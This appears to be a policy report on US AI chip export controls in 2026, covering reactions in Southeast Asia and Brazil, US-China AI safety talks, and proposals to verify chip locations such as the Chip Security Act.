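**Malaysia** has more to lose, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply with the new restrictions, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Three days before Washington announced the rule, Malaysian officials had begun to check whether imported chips had left the country. The Megaspeed scandal and the threat of American action may have prompted those checks, but the rule itself cannot have.

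Thailand said it was prepared. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a transit hub for these goods and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials had already raided a Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026 in an inquiry the FBI requested. They found unused server racks without GPUs, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there.

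**Brazil** was the least accommodating of the five, though its response was mild. The government emphasised that the rule required authorisation and was not a ban, and it set up a task force under two ministers to measure the effects. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that officials had not ruled out negotiating with Washington or contesting the rule. They also acknowledged that the United States had broad control over the supply of these chips, which explains their caution.

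American officials said they listed Brazil because its data centres were growing rapidly and Huawei had a cloud business there. They did not accuse the country of deliberately sending chips to China. ABES, a Brazilian software association, complains that the exemption for American-owned companies puts local competitors at a disadvantage. Amazon can equip a data centre in São Paulo without waiting for a licence, while a Brazilian rival has to apply for one. Because the rule promotes American cloud companies as well as restricting China, a government may find it harder to accept as a security measure.

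Brazil may also be able to bargain with its minerals. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) refers to a Brazilian offer of minerals for chips. Brazil has some of the world's largest rare earth reserves, and a deal that helped to develop them could in time reduce China's leverage over American manufacturers, though that would first require mines and refineries.

These statements date from the first few weeks and are easier to make than arrests or inspections. The five governments can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. How far they cooperate after that will probably depend on how quickly BIS grants licences to their companies.

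### Do governments turn to China or build their own?

Most of the evidence that pressure from the controls will drive countries towards Chinese suppliers consists of announcements, few of which have led to known purchases of Chinese AI chips. This is still a common objection to the controls, and a plausible one, since a buyer who fears losing one supplier has good reason to look for another.

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei within a day. The announcement showed that Malaysian officials were at least considering a Chinese supplier, and the withdrawal suggests that they worried about the American reaction. Three thousand chips would have been very few compared with the hundreds of thousands that companies planned to install in Malaysian data centres.

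In November 2026, the day after Washington announced the new rule, Wong said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed with a Chinese proposal to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation. CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* quotes him as saying that the plans were at a very early stage, and his examples were self-driving vehicles, industrial AI and advanced manufacturing. This should not be treated as retaliation or a change of supplier, since the plans were so preliminary and a country can buy such applications from China and still run its data centres on Nvidia chips.

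Brazil was already using Huawei's cloud service before the rule, and this was one of the reasons for it. The case shows that American officials react to Chinese suppliers, but it is weak evidence about whether American pressure creates demand for them.

The chips themselves help to explain why so few buyers have switched. On Epoch AI's price assumptions, Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. A buyer who cares only about calculation would therefore get

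1 / 3.4 ≈ 29 percent

as much from Huawei for the same money. Even if a refused licence left the buyer with nothing, it would do better to apply for the American chip unless it put the chance of refusal above 71 percent. In reality it could still go to Huawei after a refusal, so the threshold is higher, although a long wait has costs of its own.

Huawei's chips compete better with American ones at running finished models than at training new ones. A telecoms company that mainly wants AI to answer customers' questions might therefore switch to Huawei over even a modest risk that Washington would refuse it American chips. But Huawei will have few chips to export until its memory shortage eases. That may happen around 2028, and American leverage over third countries could then weaken.

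Countries can also hedge by building "sovereign AI", meaning data centres and models under their own control. The American government gave foreign customers a strong reason to want this in June 2026, when it ordered a halt to foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. A company can immediately lose a model it uses over a network, but chips in its own country keep running. The order is therefore better evidence of the danger of depending on American models than of depending on American chips. A government that wants protection from such an order can run an open-weight model, possibly a Chinese one, on Nvidia chips it already owns.

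For now, however, sovereign AI mostly increases demand for American chips. The Emirati and Saudi projects rely on them, and the European Union's plans for very large public computing centres depend on advanced processors that Europe does not make. These projects give a country more control over its data and the models it runs, but it still has to buy the next generation of chips from the same supplier.

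The November rule also makes this kind of independence harder to achieve. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said that telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects would suffer because they want to own their chips. Companies that rent from American cloud providers would be less affected. He expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and lenders to wait until they knew when the chips would arrive. Some Malaysian deals had been on hold even before the rule. In the short run, the rule pushes customers towards American cloud companies, which makes their governments more dependent on Washington and gives them more reason to reduce that dependence.

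## Do chip controls help or hinder agreements on AI safety?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to warn each other of serious AI incidents, although most American chip controls remained in force. By late November neither had publicly accepted a binding limit on the AI it develops. Supporters of such a limit disagree about whether chip controls make it more likely. Some argue that Beijing will accept limits only once it expects to lose the AI race, so Washington must keep or tighten the controls first. Others argue that the controls convince Beijing that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. The talks so far are compatible with both views because they have required very little of either government.

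### The argument for a lead first

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a full version of the first argument shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Its author, Chris McGuire, led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, proposes a dialogue limited to safety, combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. He reasons as follows:

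1. Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists or criminals using dangerous AI.
2. As long as it believes it can catch up, it will refuse limits that would stop it from doing so.
3. Tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.
4. A Chinese government that far behind would see American AI as a grave threat, and would negotiate to get even modest limits on it.
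5. It would keep its own side of the agreement, because the United States could use its better AI to detect violations and punish them.
6. Washington should therefore tighten the controls now and negotiate limits later.

McGuire's figure of eight months is slightly above the other estimates of the American lead. He does not show how he gets from eight months to 18 or 24. A lead that long would require Washington to close every route by which Chinese companies obtain American computing power, including smuggling.

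He rejects two alternatives as gambles. The United States could loosen the controls and hope that China complied with an agreement, or it could wait for an AI emergency as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. He also doubts that China would bargain in good faith today, because it dislikes arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have claimed that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

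Some supporters of the controls similarly argue that the United States should lift them only as part of an agreement to pause AI development jointly, just as a country gives up weapons as part of a treaty rather than before it. If the United States let China have equal computing power first, they say, China would be well placed to race and would have no reason to stop.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave a different reason for tighter controls in a policy memo of May 2026. According to the news site Domino Theory, the company argued that if Chinese models catch up, developers in both countries will release products faster and spend less time making them safe. Both governments may then avoid regulating AI "for fear of falling behind". On this view, an American lead makes AI safer even without an agreement with China. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers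 and would gain commercially if they had fewer chips. American developers also compete with one another, so a longer lead over China would remove only part of the pressure to hurry.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument during the Beijing summit, telling CNBC that he doubted the two governments "would be having the same discussions" if China were "this far ahead of us". He did not say how much export controls contributed to the US lead. His remark is also in tension with McGuire's argument, since Bessent thought the existing lead was enough to start useful talks, while McGuire thinks it is too small to produce a real agreement.

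McGuire's historical example only partly supports his argument. By his account, American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and within nine months of it the two governments agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban. The test ban shows that a country that is behind may accept a binding limit. But the United States had also been well ahead in nuclear weapons while the talks were failing, so its lead alone was not enough. The first agreements to limit the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers. The crisis explains the timing of the test ban better than the lead does, and McGuire rejects waiting for a crisis.

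A longer lead could also make the United States itself less willing to accept limits. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). McGuire's plan depends on a future administration building up a large advantage and then agreeing to give up part of it.

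### The argument from distrust

Critics of the controls start from trust rather than bargaining strength. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A government will limit its own AI only if it believes that its rival will do the same and is not using the agreement to get ahead.
2. Beijing regards the chip controls as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI as a whole, including its civilian uses.
3. It therefore suspects that American safety proposals have the same purpose.
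4. Restraint also brings China no reward, because Washington withholds the chips whether or not Chinese developers are careful.
5. If Washington wants an agreement, it should ease the controls or at least offer to.

The complaint about rewards would no longer be convincing if the US offered to relax the controls in exchange for safety commitments. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the safety dialogue, so under his plan the controls could push China towards an agreement, but the US could not offer to relax them in return for one.

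Chinese leaders have expressed this suspicion in general terms. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* reports that his foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the "fairness" the two presidents had agreed on meant rejecting zero-sum games and not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages". A two-year American lead maintained by export controls is close to what Wang ruled out. Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University, told Global Times that these principles were consistent with China's long-standing approach to the United States. Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*, reports that on 13 November Wang told American visitors in Beijing that he wanted more cooperation on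 AI and opposed defining security too broadly.

These statements show that Beijing resents American restrictions, but none of them makes cooperation on AI safety conditional on access to chips. The evidence for such a condition comes from American officials who took part in earlier talks.

In November 2025 Xi also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. Critics of the controls can cite Xi's proposal as a sign that China wants common rules if it helps to write them. McGuire could reply that a body devoted to sharing AI would also help China catch up.

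Some American critics think the way supporters defend the controls also does damage. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, objected that Anthropic did not explain in its memo how safety talks would survive the diplomatic consequences of tighter controls. He argued that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the controls "an act of aggression" and suggests that Washington consider loosening them in return for a pact on AI safety. He argues that the United States should be willing to compromise on the controls because they did not stop China from creating powerful AI. But China would concede little for relief from ineffective controls, so his proposal makes more sense if they have slowed China without stopping it, as most of the evidence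 suggests.

Within the AI safety community, critics of the controls point out that neither Biden nor Trump adopted them in order to negotiate a pause. They also argue that the United States, as the more powerful country, already has plenty of leverage over China, but the two governments have very little trust in each other, so gaining leverage but losing trust would make an agreement less likely. Supporters reply that the diplomatic damage dates from 2022 and that lifting the controls now would not undo it. The critics accept that trust would not fully recover, but think that lifting a hostile measure still builds more trust than keeping it. They cite how relations recovered after the two countries' armies fought each other in the Korean War. By 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations.

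### What the two governments agreed between 2024 and 2026

The United States and China held their first talks devoted to AI safety in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire writes that the United States sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. The Korea Times reports that, according to former Biden officials, China tied progress on safety to the removal of those controls. McGuire is a former Biden official who worked on the subject, so the two accounts may not be independent.

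Even if both accounts are right, the Geneva talks don't show which of the two arguments is correct, because Beijing would have brought up the controls whether it wanted only chips or distrusted American motives. McGuire sees the talks as proof that Beijing uses safety talks to obtain technology, but a critic of the controls can see them as proof that the controls had ruined the talks before they began.

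Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus describes their statement as brief and non-binding. The United States had relaxed none of its chip controls in return, so the controls did not prevent China from making this commitment. Neither side probably gave up much, because a leader has few reasons to hand that decision to a machine. McGuire calls the agreement sensible but sees no other military capability in which the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

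The Beijing summit of May 2026 produced even less on paper. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but does not mention AI. The evidence that the leaders discussed AI comes from officials' statements. Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most capable models away from "nonstate actors". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the following Tuesday that there would be a dialogue, but gave no details.

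Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, began the talks in New York on 20 September. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who attended, said that nobody raised export controls in the discussion of AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the dialogue was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. So the officials who discussed AI safety were also bargaining over tariffs, which would make it easy to link safety to trade later.

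Both governments published the results after Xi's visit to Washington that week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House described the same two results but called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither text limits what either country may develop or deploy. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

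On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, each government can also decide for itself which incidents to report.

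Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its restrictions on remote access. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". These quotations come from a minor outlet, BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

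The Chinese account was more general and promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which noted that the White House had not yet published its own account. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's description but doesn't confirm a commitment on military operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

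| Meeting | American chip controls at the time | Result on AI | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | In force, tightened the previous October | Talks; China reportedly asked for relief | Former American officials |
| Lima, November 2024 | In force, tightened again two weeks later | A human decides on the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Eased for the H200 | Intention to hold a dialogue | Bessent and China's foreign ministry |
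| Washington, September 2026 | Eased for the H200; not discussed in the AI talks | Dialogue and incident channel | Both governments in writing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Remote access restricted that week | Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent; China in general terms |

This record contradicts some of the bolder claims on each side. At least in 2026, Beijing did not insist on relief from the chip controls before it would talk about safety, and it agreed to a dialogue without first falling 18 months behind. If Bessent is right about Shenzhen, the two governments have extended the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons, which McGuire thought very unlikely. But the new commitment may require almost nothing, because a commander who approved an attack and then let an AI system choose all the targets would arguably have kept a human involved.

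The record is less clear on whether the controls made these results easier or harder to reach. Washington had allowed H200 sales and suspended the Affiliates Rule by the time the dialogue began, so critics of the controls can credit this easing for the better atmosphere. Supporters can point out that the most important restrictions, including those on Blackwell chips and chipmaking machines, stayed in place throughout.

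Shenzhen looks like a better test because China promised more cooperation even though Washington had just tightened the controls. But the dialogue already existed, and Beijing had other reasons to protect the summit. Triolo said in September that Chinese officials would treat any new controls as a violation of the Busan truce. If he is right, the effect on AI talks may appear only after the restrictions start to reduce Chinese companies' computing power in 2027.

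### Why a binding limit would be a better test

Both arguments are about what China would give up, and so far it has given up very little. An incident channel is useful to both governments regardless of which leads in AI, since neither wants to mistake the other's accident for an attack. China Focus argues that warning channels in general give each country its own reason to keep them working, because both are vulnerable, and that setting one up takes only one official on each side with the authority to act. On this view, narrow agreements can succeed whether the chip controls are tight or loose.

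A binding limit would be harder to accept. The essay in China Focus suggests that before releasing a powerful model, developers in both countries should test whether it can improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. A developer that failed such a test would lose time, and perhaps its place in the market. A government would agree only if it thought its rival would enforce the same rule.

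A simple model shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the AI race is worth 100 to either country and losing it is worth nothing, while limits that both countries observe are worth 60 to each. Let p be China's chance of winning the race and t the chance it sees that Washington would keep to the limits. If Washington broke them, China would lose the race. China then prefers limits if

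60 × t > 100 × p

Supporters stress that the controls lower p, which makes racing less attractive to Beijing, while critics stress that the controls also lower t, which makes limits less attractive. Either effect could be larger.

The United States has to agree as well. If we assume that it would detect any Chinese violation in time, it prefers limits if

60 > 100 × (1 − p)

The following table gives the value of limits first and the value of racing second.

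| Situation | China | United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 50%, t = 80% | 48 against 50 | 60 against 50 | China refuses |
| Controls tighten slightly: p = 45%, t = 80% | 48 against 45 | 60 against 55 | Both accept |
| The same, but trust falls: p = 45%, t = 60% | 36 against 45 | 60 against 55 | China refuses |
| Controls tighten a lot: p = 30%, t = 80% | 48 against 30 | 60 against 70 | The United States refuses |

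In this example, modest pressure produces an agreement if trust holds. Heavy pressure makes China willing to accept limits but gives the United States less reason to do so. McGuire expects that China would have little leverage by then, so the terms could favour the United States. If the limits were worth 75 to the United States and 45 to China, both would accept them even with p at 30 percent, because 36 exceeds 30 for China and 75 exceeds 70 for the United States. But such terms would confirm China's suspicion that limits exist to preserve an American advantage. If that reduced t to 60 percent, the limits would be worth only 27 to China, and it would refuse.

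If greater fear of an AI disaster led both governments to value the limits at 80 instead of 60, they would accept the limits in all four situations in the table. This illustrates McGuire's comparison with the Cuban Missile Crisis. It also suggests that evidence about shared dangers, such as the test results that Bessent wants to exchange, may do more for an agreement than any change in the chip controls.

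The two sides make different predictions about a binding agreement. If McGuire is right, Beijing will keep refusing limits while its developers are only months behind and will become interested once the controls have widened the gap, so easing the controls would reduce its interest. If the critics are right, Beijing will demand relief from the controls before it accepts any burdensome limit, and will respond to tighter controls by postponing talks or leaving the incident channel unused. It would take a conditional offer of relief seriously if it believed Washington would deliver.

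Washington could test the critics' prediction fairly quickly by offering to license a set number of chips in exchange for one specific limit, such as testing models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release. A refusal would not prove McGuire right, since Beijing might doubt the promise or want better chips. McGuire's prediction would take longer to test, because the lead would have to grow first. Trump said at Shenzhen that he opposes strong regulation of AI. Neither test is likely while he holds that view, because he would have to accept limits on American developers too.

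## Would agreements to track chips and their use work better?

Governments that trade chips for promises, or accept limits on their own AI, need to know whether the other side complies, and tracking could tell them part of this. Within about a year, exporters could cheaply check whether the chips they sell are still in the right country. Checking what the chips are doing requires inspectors inside data centres, and nobody has a reliable way to check which AI systems an army uses. Tracking also depends on export controls, because foreign buyers would accept it mainly to get American chips. It therefore suits countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates better than China, which makes some of its own chips and suspects that American tracking could be used for spying or sabotage.

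### Three levels of tracking

In its basic form, deployment tracking is a checkable record of where AI chips are installed. A more detailed record also shows whether the chips are used to train models or run them, and the most detailed lists the AI systems in use, including military ones.

| Subject of the record | What the owner declares | Who could check | What the owner could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
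| Location | Type, serial number and site of each chip | Exporters, auditors, export officials | Smuggled chips and chips from unregistered makers |
| Class of work | Training or running models, and the amount of calculation | Inspectors, or monitoring devices at the site | Training that looks like ordinary use, or a run split between sites |
| AI systems in use | Each model, its operator and its purpose | Inspectors, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies | Copies of a model, and almost anything military |

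A chip's location is the easiest thing to track because chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories. New chips can be recorded as they leave the factory, but older ones are harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments look for older chips through supply chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

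The cheapest way to check what kind of work the chips do is to review documents. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) proposes that exporters compare a customer's declared use with corporate records and other public information. This would expose a supposed hospital group that owns no hospitals, but not a real one that rents its chips to an AI developer. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. Even an inspector on site might find it hard to distinguish training a model from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from the best ones, so for much of the time its chips do the same work as chips that serve customers.

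A record of the AI systems in use would be much harder to trust than a record of chips. A model is a file that its owner can copy to other chips, and a system that guides a drone can run on a processor too small for any registry to cover. Armed forces also do not open their networks to a rival's inspectors. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a promise to keep a human involved in major military operations. Inspectors could not verify that promise from a list of chips, or even of models, because it concerns how officers make decisions.

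For large civilian projects that use thousands of chips, governments could eventually combine six largely independent checks. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people. If the checks were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. But engineers still have to build and test much of the equipment.

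### How to check where a chip is

Location verification is based on a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and approved site. By itself, the registry contains only what people report. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual smuggling route. A shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The registry would still list the chips at the Malaysian address.

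Inspectors can test the registry by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. Suppose an operator has secretly sold 5 percent of its stock. If an inspector asks for 60 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent

The result is almost the same for a data centre with 5,000 chips and one with 100,000, so inspectors do not have to count every chip. But they still have to travel there, and Avellar recommends saving visits for high-risk exports. A video tour is cheaper, but the operator could stage it or fake it with AI.

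Signal delay allows much more frequent checks:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The delay gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

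maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of it. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

Someone cheating can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A false delay would therefore only enlarge the area where the chip might be, which would look suspicious, as an opinion article in the Washington Examiner explains. Satellite positioning is more precise but less suitable. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals can be faked and often do not penetrate data centre walls.

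A location verification system for chips could run on software alone. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that setting one up and maintaining it for several years would likely cost under $1 million, about the price of 33 H200s at $30,000 each. Even at ten times that cost, the system would be cheap compared with the value of the smuggling it is meant to detect.

The method has several limits:

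- **Borders.** Hanoi is only about 150 km from China. A server there could rule out a move across the border only if the reply arrived within 1.5 milliseconds, and detours and network equipment can easily take longer than that.
- **Sites within a country.** Two buildings 20 km apart differ by only 0.2 milliseconds. Signal delay could not reliably show whether an H200 licensed for China was in Alibaba's data centre or in a nearby military laboratory.
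- **Silent chips.** A chip in a warehouse or on a ship gives no answer, and an owner can keep a chip offline or refuse to install the software.
- **Stolen keys.** Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in another device near the server, although this would require breaking the chip's security.
- **Users.** A chip can be exactly where it should be while a Chinese company uses it over a network.

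Remote use of chips is already common. Epoch AI data cited in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* (Fernholz) suggest that companies imported 275,000 Nvidia AI processors into Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Location checks would not have flagged the ones that stayed in Malaysia and trained Chinese models.

Avellar would therefore check signal delay routinely and add a video or site inspection when something looks wrong. She thinks a check is good enough if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if it can be evaded. That is a reasonable standard for export enforcement, since catching half of all diverted chips would be far better than catching few. A treaty that limits AI development has to meet a higher standard, because a small hidden stock of chips could be enough to break it.

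### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips from the United States. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, after reports of large-scale smuggling. That July the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location checks. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act. It was awaiting final votes in both chambers on 4 December 2026.

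Lawmakers have made the bill more flexible. A July 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee, would have required location verification for every covered chip. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered in June, would let the Commerce Department choose among periodic inspections, signal checks, sworn statements from reliable companies that keep control of their chips, and other methods. Requirements could differ by region and company. The department could also keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user.

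Under that text, Commerce would report its preferred methods to Congress within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year. If Trump signed the defence act in late December, the rule would be due by the end of 2027. The final defence act may set other dates.

Congress would be giving this work to BIS, a small agency. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees and $12 million through 2031. The new employees would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Regular visits to data centres around the world would require many more people. Avellar suggests relying on exporters or on independent auditors accredited by BIS, but BIS had no accreditation system as of July 2026.

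The chip industry's main objection is that the technology is not ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", a phrase that Townhall repeats. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company can track its chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster admitted they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100.

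Nvidia's actions have since weakened the objection. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software, so that the Commerce Department could audit where the chips were. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software already covered more than 100,000 processors. That shows chip tracking can work on a considerable scale, but 100,000 is less than 2 percent of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Customers who already use the software have had little reason to falsify its data, whereas a smuggler would.

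The bill would help enforce American controls and would not require anything of the Chinese government. Its sponsor's June text does not direct the Commerce Department to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. An agreement with China would almost certainly have to cover those chips, because most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States.

### China's objections and China's chips

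China objected to tracking before the United States required it. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, as well as American experts' claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any "backdoor" for remote control.

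Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers. Windows Central's *We don't install secret tracking devices in our products* explains that the trackers were usually in the packaging and that officials used them for shipments at high risk of diversion to China. The trackers were not in shipments going directly to China and could not have controlled a chip, but the report still made it harder for Nvidia to reassure Chinese buyers.

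Beijing's complaint suited its aim of getting companies to buy Huawei's chips, but its concern would be reasonable even without that motive. Software that reports a chip's location to a foreign government could also report other things, and an update could add new functions. To address such fears, the June text states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, but it does not clearly forbid one. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to confirm it had a licence before it could connect. Washington could then disable a chip by withdrawing its licence, which is close to what the Chinese regulator warned about.

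An American registry would also miss most of the computing power inside China. ChinaTalk's estimates for early 2026, leaving out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, allow a rough calculation:

| Chips inside China | H100-equivalents | Share | Could an American registry cover them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 25% | Only if owners cooperate, since they already have the chips |
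| Smuggled | 452,000 | 25% | Unlikely |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 50% | No |

The last group is growing. Townhall's article claims, without giving a source, that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. That is plausible given Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million for the whole year. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department waive the tracking requirement if it unduly burdened American competitiveness and foreign chips outside the system had become numerous enough.

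Covering Chinese chips would require Beijing to keep its own registry and let others check it, which could expose secrets. A complete list of China's or America's AI data centres would show an enemy what to attack in a war. Inspectors who looked closely enough to distinguish training from ordinary use might also learn how a company designs its models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Measuring signal delay is less intrusive because it can confirm only a broad area, but it therefore cannot distinguish a civilian site from a military one.

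### What each side would give and get

A tracking agreement could be a reward for compliance, a condition of buying chips, or a way to enforce mutual limits. Researchers and policymakers have suggested several forms of agreement. Renting out computing power instead of selling chips would achieve some of the same aims.

| Proposal | What the United States gives | What it gets | Main obstacle with China |
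|---|---|---|---|
| Easier exports for verifiable chips | More or faster licences | Evidence that chips have not been diverted | Beijing may not want tracked chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for states with certified AI rules | Safety rules in other countries | China can make some chips itself |
| Draft agreement of November 2025 | Limits on its own AI, and inspections | The same from China | Neither government wants the limits |
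| Layered controls | Nothing | Denial that is harder to evade | There is no offer to accept |
| Rented computing power | Time on chips abroad | A benefit it can stop | Beijing would depend on Washington every month |

**Easier exports** would reward buyers who let someone check their chips. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would advise Congress on whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries. Offering this reward meets most of the conditions for leverage over the five countries that came under licence requirements in November 2026. They want the chips, cannot replace them soon and have few ways to retaliate. A published rule would also be more credible than a private deal. Singapore offered to help American officials check chips before anyone had agreed on a reward.

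The same offer is much weaker with China. Beijing limited imports of the H200 even without tracking, so it would probably value a tracked H200 less. When the sale is legal, Washington would also need to check which Chinese organisation used the chip and for what, rather than where the chip was. That would require inspections that China has never offered.

Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, has proposed a **Secure Chips Agreement** as an equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Under the agreement, an international AI agency would certify national rules for the most advanced AI, and only states with certified rules could import advanced chips.

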